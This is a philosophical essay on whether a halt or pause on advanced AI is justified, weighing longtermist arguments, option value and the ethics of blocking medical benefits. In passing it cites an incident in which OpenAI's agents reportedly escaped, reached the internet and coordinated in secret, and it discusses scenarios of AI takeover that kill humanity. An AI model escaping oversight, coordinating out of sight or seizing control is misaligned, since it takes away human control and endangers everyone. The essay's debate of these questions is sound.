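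This example shows that an act may be wrong even if it leaves no one worse off than they would otherwise have been. It does not show that empty galaxies are a tragedy, because the valley has sick people in it, and one can care how well future people live without caring how many there are. Saying that a future would be better also seems different from saying that people must make sacrifices to bring it about. Mogensen examines this gap in *Staking Our Future* in light of the non-identity problem. If the gap is real, even an enormous loss of value might not give anyone a duty to prevent it. Either way, astronomical waste is a possible loss to weigh, but the language of consent does not fit it.

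### Machines as heirs

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts Bostrom's reasoning about an asteroid but not about AI. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and might stop complex life from ever evolving again. An AI takeover would be what he calls a "catastrophe of replacement", because the machines could settle the galaxies that humans never reached. If he is right, the astronomical number of potential future lives no longer counts in the comparison between extinction risk and delay.

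Existential risk covers more than extinction, though. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom included a civilisation that gains access to all those resources and then fails to use them for anything beneficial. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligence that takes control, creates a future with almost no value, and keeps some humans alive as people keep giant pandas. So for Barnett's argument to work, the machines would have to build a good civilisation as well as survive.

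Some people fear a universe full of busy machines that feel nothing, which Barnett, borrowing a phrase from Bostrom, calls a "Disneyland without children". He thinks this fear is confused, because nobody has shown that brains have some special quality that sophisticated computers must lack. In a comment on the essay, Dylan Richardson replied that AI minds might be much stranger than Barnett supposes. They might have only brief flashes of experience, or mostly pain, and no interest in building a civilisation. Toby Tremlett raised the more practical problem that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before machines could run the power stations on their own. If the weapon killed everyone, the machines would soon stop too, much as if an asteroid had struck.

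David Denkenberger disputed the arithmetic, arguing that the astronomical numbers cancel out only if the AI's future would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. If it were worth 10% less, the difference on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10²³ lives would be 10²² lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today may only postpone it. If humans are bound to lose control eventually, prevention adds only a period of human rule that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that this argument depends entirely on the loss of control being certain. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would keep control for good would be worth ten trillion lives in this example.

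Denkenberger is right about the arithmetic, but he needs a reason to think that the human future would be better than the mach
one. Otherwise the same enormous numbers could count in favour of the machines. Vasco Grilo, who sided with Barnett, asked whether the dinosaurs would have called their own extinction bad, even though it may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge. At least one reason to doubt the machines is that, in this scenario, they have killed eight billion people. That is some evidence of how they would treat other minds, including other machines, but weaker evidence of how their descendants would behave a million years later.

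More broadly, Barnett worries that nobody can predict such distant effects, and that those of a delay may fade over time. Charlie Guthmann answered that some distant outcomes are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago who learned that humans were coming could not have foreseen cities, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that chimpanzees would decline.

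*Beyond Existential Risk* describes one way for present choices to last, *lock-in*, in which some arrangement of power or values becomes effectively permanent. Once AGI exists, people or machines might lock in the shape of a world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. The paper lists international agreements to delay AGI among the possible ways to improve the long-term future, because they would give people more time to think before these decisions.

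The same paper rejects Bostrom's rule that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. It describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Bostrom's rule favours accepting it even though that is the worse choice. A worldwide AI ban could fail in the same way if enforcing it required a permanent police state, though a pause that ended on schedule would be much less likely to.

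### Eight billion out of 10²³

Many people will find this reasoning monstrous. Eight billion people are less than a ten-trillionth of 10²³. At ten trillion forgone lives per second, the death of everyone on Earth would matter about as much as a delay of one thousandth of a second. A theory that gives all living people almost no weight seems wrong about what morality is for. It also doesn't particularly help the case against AI, because the people a takeover would kill count for as little in the sum as the patients who die waiting for a cure.

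Some philosophers think the trouble comes from adding up benefits across people. In their view, preventing any number of mild headaches could not justify letting one person die, because no single headache sufferer has a claim nearly as strong as that person's. Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues that such views conflict with *strong longtermism*, roughly the thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. The conflict also arises when choices involve risk, as any decision about AI does.

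In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), the leading defenders of strong longtermism, limit their argument about what people ought to do. Their principle, quoted in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, is that people should choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, as long as this breaks no serious moral prohibition and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. That essay calls the principle extremely modest and maintains that someone can accept it while caring about people as individuals. But the limits matter a great deal for a halt. A patient who loses thirty years of life has not made a small sacrifice, at least by ordinary standards, and if blocking her cure counts as harming her, the principle may not apply.

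Another objection is *fanaticism*, letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit override everything else. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism gives two replies from Greaves and MacAskill. The first is that refusing ever to be fanatical also has implausible consequences, and the second is that the probabilities may not be so tiny. The second reply applies fairly well to AI if one accepts estimates that put the danger at 10% or more. It applies less well to a particular halt, because nobody knows how much of that danger the halt would remove.

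Longtermists have recently made more modest claims. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form of the view, which is all that the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive form that would govern far more of what people do. They do not decide between the two. On the minimal form, concern for the far future need not consume every hospital's budget. But existential risk is the standard example of where even the minimal form applies, so the distinction will not reassure someone waiting for a treatment that a halt would postpone.

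One could also put a ceiling on how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy people who live in freedom and peace. It seems mad to accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better, however many galaxies it would fill. If there is a ceiling, extra galaxies add little once life is going well enough, which weakens the case for gambling everything on them. The paper discusses this idea without endorsing it as a guide to the future's value.

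Others try to protect the living by treating the creation of happy people as neutral. Steele (2022) argues that this protects them less than one would hope, because enough future lives can still offset a severe decline in present ones, an effect that the philosopher John Broome named "greedy neutrality". Steele recommends challenging the longtermists' factual assumptions instead.

The case for delay can be made without assuming that humanity will settle the stars. Suppose that it stays on Earth for another 10,000 years, with eight billion people at a time who each live for a century. That makes 800 billion future lives, about a hundred times the number of people alive now, so one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to eight billion lives. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. If a life that never begins counts as much as one cut short,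 the delay he rejects is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one percentage point. To resist this version of the argument, he would have to deny that possible people count nearly as much as actual ones, or that a ten-year delay would reduce the risk by that much.

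## The case that building and halting differ

Supporters of a halt can also answer the cost-of-delay argument without counting future lives, by arguing that halting AI and building it are different kinds of act. They claim four differences. Building superintelligence adds a new threat to everyone's life, while a halt leaves existing threats in place. Extinction is permanent, unlike a halt, which governments can lift. A halt can exempt useful, narrower AI systems. And a legislature or a public vote can authorise a halt, while nobody has given AI companies similar authority for their plans.

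### What the proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed end date. The signatories want it to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, praises AI tools that could help solve pressing problems, but the statement does not distinguish such tools from steps towards superintelligence.

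Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has worked out a halt in much more detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. Countries would forbid any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor every run that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Companies could keep using the models they had but could not train another on even that scale.

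The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the limit on training would no longer stop it. They exempt safe AI built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars, but concede that the research ban may have to be fairly broad within AI. A company could therefore train a program to read X-rays, but might not be allowed to develop a training method that would make it much better.

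According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs in San Francisco want to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the companies' best systems on the date of the complaint. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI run research into stronger systems by itself. A judge would have to decide whether a program that designs drugs better than any existing model, but does nothing else, counts as "more capable".

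Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in early September after hearing how OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and coordinated in secret (Sanders 2026, *Pause AI Development NOW*). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place (Fortune 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*) and permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A later Congress could repeal the ban, but its sponsors clearly want more than a short delay.

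### Keeping the choice open

Irreversibility is the strongest of the four claims, because it can favour waiting even when the odds favour building. The survivors of a mistaken halt can correct it, but a mistaken launch might leave nobody to correct it or to compensate. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite a filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

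*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose there is a 75% chance that people could control superintelligence. Life without superintelligence scores 0, a successful launch now scores 100, and a catastrophe scores −200. The world can build now or wait ten years while researchers find out whether control is possible. Deaths and lost prosperity during the wait would reduce the score for a successful launch from 100 to 80.

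- Building now is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25.
- Waiting, and then building only if control is possible, is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60.

Waiting is better than building now, and building now is better than never building. Delay loses 15 points on average (0.75 × 20), while knowing when not to build saves 50 (0.25 × 200), which is the option value. The net gain from waiting is therefore 35 points.

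The result depends on researchers learning something during the delay. If they learn nothing in ten years, the world faces the same gamble for a smaller prize, worth only 10 points, and it should have built at once. Each extra ten percentage points in the chance of spotting the danger adds five points to the value of waiting. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if researchers have at least a 30% chance of spotting the danger, assuming no false alarms.

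Bostrom accepts this kind of reasoning. In one of his models, a developer repeatedly tests a finished system, launches soon if it keeps passing, and keeps working on it if it fails. The developer does better with the tests than without them. But Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study, so he would hurry to that point and pause there.

Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a developer who plans to stop just in time may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The July incident gives this view some support. The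 plaintiffs in San Francisco say OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped, which is a poor sign for any plan that relies on pausing at the last moment.

A successful launch might be hard to reverse too. Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US imagine a well-meaning superintelligence whose advice is so good that people stop making large decisions themselves. They fear that humanity would become "a domesticated species", alive and perhaps happy but no longer in charge. But many people with a fatal illness would accept that risk.

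### The patients who cannot wait

A government that lifts a halt cannot bring back the people who died during it. A woman with two years to live would die before a ten-year halt ended, so for her the halt is as final as extinction.

Suppose that a successful launch now would cure her in time and give her another 30 years, while a failed one would kill her at once. With the same odds as before, building now gives her 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 years on average, while waiting gives her two years. Waiting ten years would allow a better-informed decision, which is worth a lot to the people who will still be alive, but it doesn't help her because she will have died by then.

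Supporters of a halt can reply that after a needless halt, people can still admit the error, build the technology and cure later patients, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. This is a good reason to wait, and they could offer it to the woman as a justification. But it doesn't show that she loses nothing from the halt, or that she agreed to that loss to keep everyone else's options open. So it doesn't refute the weak conclusion of the cost-of-delay argument, that a halt imposes costs on people who did not choose it.

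### How a pause could become permanent

The example also assumed that the world would build superintelligence as soon as it proved safe, but a halt might never end. If the chance of a permanent halt were above about 58%, waiting would be worse than building now, even if research were certain to reveal the danger. If research had only an even chance of revealing the danger, waiting would be worth 35 points, and the threshold would fall to about 29%.

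Bostrom thinks that simple procrastination could make a halt permanent. Leaders might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off entering the cold water. They need not be irrational. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, waiting a few more decades may always suit them, and by the time it no longer does, others may have replaced them.

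Competition normally limits this sort of delay, because a leading company's pause ends when a rival catches up. Under a strict worldwide treaty there would be no rival, and an international body with wide discretion over timing could keep postponing the end of the halt. This is a serious problem for MIRI's plan, because the strictness that stops reckless developers from evading the halt also removes the pressure to end it.

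Stigma could have the same effect. Bostrom expects a moratorium to last longer if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose building such a movement on anger over jobs lost to AI, to win a long-lasting international ban. They would much prefer reliable AI to a blanket ban if researchers could achieve it. But they admit that the movement might also stigmatise or ban research into making AI safe, for fear that it would lead to machines that replace workers. If that happened, the world would bear the harms of delay without learning how to make AI safe.

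Ending a halt could also be dangerous. If governments had banned only the use of powerful AI, companies might have kept developing it, and very capable systems would arrive all at once when the ban ended, without gradual testing in the real world. Bostrom has a similar worry about a pause during which chips and algorithms keep improving.

A lot depends on the conditions for restarting. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including years of success in aligning AI (making its aims match people's), expert agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. Elmore and De Simone list seven more that might have to be met after researchers have solved alignment. One is broad consensus, for example through a global referendum, and another is a cultural shift towards thinking more deeply about the future. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the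 chance of meeting all seven would be about 21%. Elmore and De Simone also want people to compare superintelligence with an indefinite pause, so they would evidently accept never restarting.

The treaty might also end too soon. Scher and colleagues warn that countries outside the treaty, or secret projects in member countries, could defeat it. World leaders might then have to choose between letting a covert project win and scrapping the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed a treaty that can last for decades but which leaders can end earlier.

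Even a ban that lasted for centuries would leave people who could repeal it. Halting is therefore more reversible than building, but how much this matters in practice depends on whether people would repeal the ban. A treaty that lapsed unless its members voted to renew it would help, because inaction would then end the halt instead of prolonging it. But the treaty might lapse before anyone had learned how to build superintelligence safely.

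### Two starting points

The claim that building adds a threat, while a halt leaves old ones in place, depends on which baseline one chooses. Elmore and De Simone reject the idea that the world should return to "progress as usual" once AI seems safe. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air and ask whether that felt like progress. In their view, people look back at technologies that turned out well and assume that superintelligence will too. Their baseline is a world without superintelligence, and they expect its builders to justify the change, whereas Barnett starts from the freedom to invent and expects justification from anyone who restricts it.

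If a patient will die in 2031 unless AI produces a cure in 2030, who is imposing something on whom depends on which baseline we use.

| | Baseline: no superintelligence | Baseline: progress as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Puts everyone at a new risk | Changes nothing, because it was going to happen |
| Halting | Changes nothing, because she would have died anyway | Takes away her cure |
| Who imposes? | The builders | Those who halt AI |

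Taken literally, both baselines lead to absurd results. If the baseline is progress as usual, a launch that killed everyone would impose nothing on them, because it was already coming. By the same reasoning, a factory could excuse poisoning a river by showing that it had always planned to. But if the baseline is a world without the new technology, a man who burned down a warehouse of new vaccine the night before the first delivery would have taken nothing from the people waiting for it.

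Choosing the baseline instead by what people are entitled to would assume an answer to the question in dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether developers are entitled to build superintelligence and whether patients are entitled to its cures. Bostrom's point that the present is not safe doesn't settle this dispute either, because it doesn't establish which path anyone has a right to.

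To avoid circular arguments, each side needs a principle that people already accept in cases unrelated to AI. One is Barnett's presumption of liberty, which hardly anyone would question if the invention were a better bicycle. Another is that nobody may expose strangers to a serious risk of death without their permission, which is why people object to drunk drivers and badly built dams. When the two conflict, most people give priority to the principle about risk.

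That favours supporters of a halt, provided the risk is serious. Everyone tolerates small risks from strangers, such as drivers who pass through a village without asking its permission. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far outside what society accepts elsewhere. Nuclear regulators, for example, take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Barnett thinks extinction is very unlikely, so he could accept the same rule but deny that it applies here. So one can defend the choice of baseline without circular reasoning, but only by estimating the risk. Even if the builders have no right to go ahead, the patient may still have a complaint against whoever blocks her cure.

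The argument from option value doesn't depend on the baseline. In the example, never building superintelligence scored 0, building it now 25 and waiting 60. If building now is the baseline instead, 25 is subtracted from every score, so never building scores −25, building now 0 and waiting 35. Waiting still scores 35 points more than building now. A supporter of a halt could therefore give up the claim about baselines and still argue for waiting, but could no longer say that only the builders impose anything.

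## Does blocking a benefit harm people?

Step 4 of the cost-of-delay argument assumes that a patient who misses a cure because of a halt has suffered the relevant kind of loss, and that blocking the cure is as serious as causing the loss directly. Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued about both points in an online discussion. Barnett wrote that pausing AI would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another commenter objected to the word "harm", pointing out that a cancer patient can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before finding the cure, or an agency for denying the research a grant.

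Barnett replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient. He thinks a government also harms patients if it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. He contrasted this with someone who chooses not to work on medicine.

The commenter agreed about the gunman but doubted that force made the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not everyone the scientist's discoveries might have helped. Barnett thought lawsuits were beside the point, since he would be dead whatever people called it.

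The commenter then conceded that a person who dies of cancer suffers a harm, but argued that the disease is responsible for it and that most people would blame the disease before they blamed anyone who had slowed research. The commenter also argued that nobody has a right to a scientist's future work unless the public has already paid for it, and suggested saying that a halt has a *cost* in lives, as Bostrom does.

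By this point they agreed that the death was bad for the patient and that policymakers should take it into account. They still disagreed about whether the people who blocked the cure had caused the harm. If blocking a cure counts as causing harm, a halt is harder to justify. The lawsuits are weak evidence either way, because courts also reject claims for practical reasons and governments often give themselves immunity. Barnett conceded that he could not sue policymakers over a halt, but said he would still oppose one.

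### Worse off than otherwise

Barnett's position fits the *counterfactual account* of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a woman dies of cancer in 2031 under a ban, but would have lived until 2061 without it. On this account, the ban harms her because she loses 30 years of life. It doesn't matter whether the ban kills her or only stops someone from saving her.

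The problem with the counterfactual account is that many other things harm her too. If the one researcher who would have found the cure retires early, the woman loses the same 30 years, so the retirement harms her as much as the ban would have. Philosophers discuss this problem using an example in which Batman is about to give Robin some golf clubs and then changes his mind. Robin is worse off than he would have been, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Many people find this absurd, because Batman never owed him any clubs.

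The philosopher Nathan Hanna accepts the conclusion. Suppose the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin a gift. Hanna says the Joker harms Robin by getting Batman to change his mind, which prevents Robin from getting a benefit. It would be odd if the Joker's scheme harmed Robin but Batman's change of mind, which it worked through, did not.

If Hanna is right, Barnett can still say that a ban harms patients. But that accusation is much weaker if "harm" also applies to anyone who decides not to give a present they had planned to give. Barnett also wants to distinguish the gunman from the retiring scientist, and he can't use this account to do so.

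The counterfactual account also goes wrong when something else would have caused the harm anyway. The philosopher Matthew Hanser imagines a man who has swallowed a poison that will kill him in six months. A second enemy had planned to shoot him that day, but hears about the poison and decides not to. The victim lives six months longer than he would have without the poison, so on the counterfactual account the poisoner has benefited him. Hanser accepts that the extra months are a benefit, but insists that the poisoner harms the man by killing him. The same problem arises if two countries ban the same research and either ban alone would have prevented the cure. Neither ban leaves the woman worse off than she would have been without it, so the account implies that neither harms her, although she would have lived 30 years longer if neither country had banned the research.

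Hanser has sketched an account of the harm in death that does not depend on such comparisons. He locates the harm in the loss of vital powers, such as the ability to think, which are good to have apart from anything they add to well-being. The poison destroys the man's vital powers, whatever the second enemy would have done. The woman with cancer also loses hers, so she suffers a harm, as Barnett insists. But the cancer destroys them, while the ban removes something that might have protected them. The commenter could therefore admit that she suffers a harm and still deny that the ban inflicted it. This does not settle how wrong it is to remove the protection.

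### Boulders and safety nets

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard describes a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. She sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, and it seems she may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get through only by pushing it towards Charlie. Again two men would live and one would die, but hardly anyone thinks she may push it. The usual explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

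In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith objects that such distinctions don't matter in the right way to the people who may be harmed. Charlie ends up under the boulder in both cases. Barnett makes the same complaint when he remarks that he would still be dead.

The philosopher Warren Quinn offered an answer based on rights. He argued that if other people were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, the man's body would in effect belong to the community. Charlie has an interest in avoiding that throughout his life, not only in his last minute. His say over his own body does not extend to where the rescuer drives. Quinn was writing about what it takes to justify an act, and he allowed that an unjustified failure to save someone could be as bad as an unjustified killing.

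A ban on AI removes something that would have stopped a harm already on its way, so it differs from both pushing the boulder and driving past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains how philosophers disagree about such cases. Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, looked at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop it, or if they *enable* it by removing an obstacle. Quinn looked instead at a person's most direct contribution to the harm. The person does harm if that contribution is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. So a state that bans a cure allows the patient's death on the usual reading of Foot, but does her harm on Quinn's account, because forbidding something is an action.

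Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes killing and sometimes letting die. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die. In another case, a man discovers that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote village. The man phones to stop the payment. Although phoning is an action, it seems no worse than never having given.

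Under McMahan's rule, removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more effort from that person or isn't working yet.

Woollard tests whether the enemy's malice is what makes his act look like killing by giving the person who takes the net a decent motive. He now needs it to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. Woollard argues that he may take the net if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the person who is falling. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), she gives a similar case with cars. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car will stop it. Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he drives that car to hospital at once. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if it is his own, but not if it is Victor's.

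That paper also discusses experiments by Christian Barry, Gerhard Øverland and a colleague, who asked ordinary people whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm. The participants disagreed, but they were more inclined to say it does if the person removing the barrier knew that someone would be badly hurt and could easily have left it alone. So whether people call an act harm depends partly on how much they already blame the person who did it. Someone who thinks a halt is reckless will probably call it harm, while someone who thinks it is prudent will probably call it a failure to help. Neither label is therefore good evidence about whether the halt is wrong.

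### Hanser on preventing rescue

In 1999 Hanser argued that killing and letting die leave out a third category, preventing people from being saved. In his main example, a car is heading for a cliff and a rock in its path would stop it, but somebody moves the rock and the driver dies. This isn't a standard killing, because something else sent the car towards the cliff, and it isn't letting die, because the person who moved the rock did more than fail to prevent a death.

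Hanser classes preventing rescue as a way of doing harm because it deprives the driver of the benefit of being saved, though the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his category as distinct from both doing and allowing. He also says it infringes a negative right, since the driver could demand that others leave the rock alone. Yet he considers preventing rescue morally equivalent to letting someone die.

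If Hanser is right, Foot and Quinn were wrong about why killing is worse than letting die. They said killing infringes a negative right, which is stronger than the positive right to be saved. But moving the rock infringes a negative right too, and Hanser thinks it is no worse than standing by.

He proposes looking at what each right protects. A killer violates the victim's right to continued life. Someone who moves the rock violates a right to life-saving aid by interfering with the aid, and a bystander who could have helped violates the same right by withholding aid. On this proposal, the right to continued life is stronger, even though violating either right may have an equally bad outcome.

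One reason to accept this comes from a puzzle about a man under fire in a crowd. He may duck, even though the bullet will then hit the person behind him, but he may not use that person as a shield. Hanser suggests that ducking only prevents a rescue, because the man's body would have stopped the bullet, whereas using the person as a shield is killing. Hanser also considers someone who can bring medicine to five people only by dislodging the rock in the driver's path. He compares this to redistributing a benefit, such as moving the only net to where it will catch more people. Running over the driver to deliver the medicine would be different.

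Hanser adds that a person can be deprived of a rescue only if it was "actually in the offing". In one variation, a bomb would have killed the driver even if the rock had stopped his car. Whoever moves the rock then exposes him to a risk of harm but does not deprive him of a rescue. Similarly, if an AI would have killed everyone before it cured anybody, banning it prevents no rescues, however promising its medical research looked. Hanser also holds that the person who moves the rock harms the driver even if someone else was certain to move it otherwise. So a state could not defend its ban on the grounds that a neighbouring country would have stopped the same research.

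The comparison with letting die also holds only when other things are equal. Preventing a rescue by taking away resources the victim needs is worse if the person who takes them does not own them. Hanser says that when someone switches off a life-support machine, it matters greatly who does it, why, and by what authority.

Others draw the lines differently. Samuel Rickless needs no third category, because he thinks that removing a barrier to a harm already on its way is always a form of allowing, and that examples with malicious characters mislead people about this. Barry and Øverland place the third category, enabling harm, between the other two. In their view, a person must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources* (Hall 2008) discusses "denials of resources" and connects their morality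 with how a political society distributes things. Hall, McMahan, Woollard and Hanser agree that much depends on who has a claim to the barrier. If they are right, blocking a rescue can be anything from refusing to lend one's net to something close to murder, so the second half of step 4 is too simple.

### A laboratory, a state and a campaigner

A laboratory that stops its own research is like the owner who takes back his net. Under McMahan's rule, it allows harm, because it provided the work and the work isn't protecting anyone yet. The philosopher Frances Kamm observes that when one person lets another die, the victim loses only the life he would have had with that person's help. Similarly, when a laboratory stops its research, patients lose only the life they would have had with its help.

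There are exceptions when someone has made others dependent on a benefit or removes it for a trivial reason. A surgeon who leaves halfway through an operation has made the patient dependent on him, and a company that switched off software already keeping people alive would be in much the same position. Woollard notes that many people would call it murder if someone pulled away his own net just to save its expensive frame from the heat. But proposed halts mostly concern models that nobody has built, and the reason for them is far from trivial.

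Barnett is right that banning the research differs from refusing to fund medical research. A state that bans the research prevents a rescue, and it wrongs or at least thwarts both the patient and the laboratory that wanted to help her. The state cannot say that it is only withdrawing its own help, because the laboratory's computers don't belong to it. Under Hanser's exception, a ban may therefore be harder to justify than letting people die.

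Delaying advanced AI also differs from taking medicine out of a patient's cupboard, because she doesn't own a cure that nobody has discovered, although the law may give her some claim to share in the benefits of science. Governments often limit what others may do for the sick. Almost every country forbids the sale of kidneys, for instance, and some people die because they can't legally buy one. Supporters of that law owe those patients a good reason, but it would be strange to say that the legislators killed them.

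Barry and Øverland hold that people who enable a harm must do more to protect its victims than people who merely allow it. If they are right, a government that banned AI research would owe the sick more than it did before, perhaps extra money for ordinary medical research and permission for any safe medical software.

On the counterfactual account, a campaigner harms patients by persuading a laboratory to stop, just as the Joker harms Robin. But in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein points out that when someone's free choice comes between an act and a death, people normally hold that person responsible, not whoever acted earlier. The exception is an accomplice, who encourages a wrong or deliberately supplies the means for it.

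The campaigner encourages the laboratory to stop, but he is an accomplice to a wrong only if the laboratory wrongs someone by stopping. If it could have stopped on its own without wronging anyone, it does not wrong anyone by stopping because he convinced it. Lying about the risks or threatening the staff would bring him much closer to Barnett's gunman. A campaigner who calls for a ban shares in any wrong the ban does, so he can defend himself only if he can defend the state for imposing it.

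### A rescuer who endangers bystanders

The surgeon in Barnett's analogy doesn't endanger anyone else in the hospital. Another commenter pointed this out, saying that the cure must not have serious side effects for other people, "which is the whole point of the AI debate". Barnett admitted that his case depends largely on this condition.

Hosein adapts a case from Foot. Five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over a man lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver must not do it. If a police officer blocks the road, the five drown. They would have lived if she had stayed away, so she harms them on the counterfactual account. She also prevents their rescue. Yet she does not seem to wrong them, because the driver had no right to save them in that way.

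Another of Hosein's arguments helps to explain why. If a man promises a woman somebody else's iPod in exchange for theatre tickets, she gets no right to the iPod, because it was not his to give. Similarly, a bodyguard can promise to step in front of a punch, but he can't give his client a right to have a stranger stabbed. The drowning people may have a strong claim to help, but it does not extend to the body of the man in the road. Even if an AI company had promised a patient a cure, it could not have given her a right to have the company put other people in serious danger. Stopping the company would therefore take away something she badly needed but was not entitled to.

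Sunstein's point that people mind losses more than missed gains can't explain the verdict, even though the man in the road has a life to lose and the five are as good as dead already. In a case from Kamm, a plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours, and a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom. A sixth healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, but it still seems wrong to run over the one to save the five.

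AI developers would be risking other people's lives, but nobody thinks every such risk is forbidden. Ambulances are allowed to speed, even though they occasionally hit pedestrians. A police officer who stopped an ambulance because of a one-in-a-million risk would wrong the patient inside, but stopping it would not wrong the patient if its brakes had failed on a crowded street.

How much a delay must reduce the risk from AI depends on whether blocking a benefit counts as causing harm. Barnett's figure for a ten-year delay is nearly a billion deaths. If all deaths count equally, the delay has to cut the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by about 12.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. But if it is wrong to kill one person to save five, the deaths a rescuer causes must count more than five times as much as those she fails to prevent. If AI would cause its deaths and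 the delay would only fail to prevent deaths, counting the former five times as much lowers the required cut to roughly 2.5 points.

The weight may well be higher. Suppose someone would stop an ambulance carrying one dying patient as soon as its chance of killing a pedestrian passed 8%. For that person, causing a death is 12.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one. With that weight, even a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point, which Barnett rejects, just breaks even. This calculation counts only deaths among people now alive. It also applies the same weight to certain deaths and to risks, which philosophers could dispute. Barnett might also reply that the delay he has in mind would cut the risk by far less than a point.

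AI differs from the drowning case in an important way, because most of the people it endangers might also benefit from its cures, whereas the man in the road gains nothing from the rescue. An ambulance service puts every resident at a little risk but still improves nearly everyone's chances, so residents have good reason to want one. If AI developers could show the same of AI, a patient would have a much stronger complaint against whoever stopped them. But a launch would expose a healthy student of 20 and a dying woman of 80 to the same danger, though they have very different amounts to gain. Even people with good reason to accept the risk may not have accepted it.

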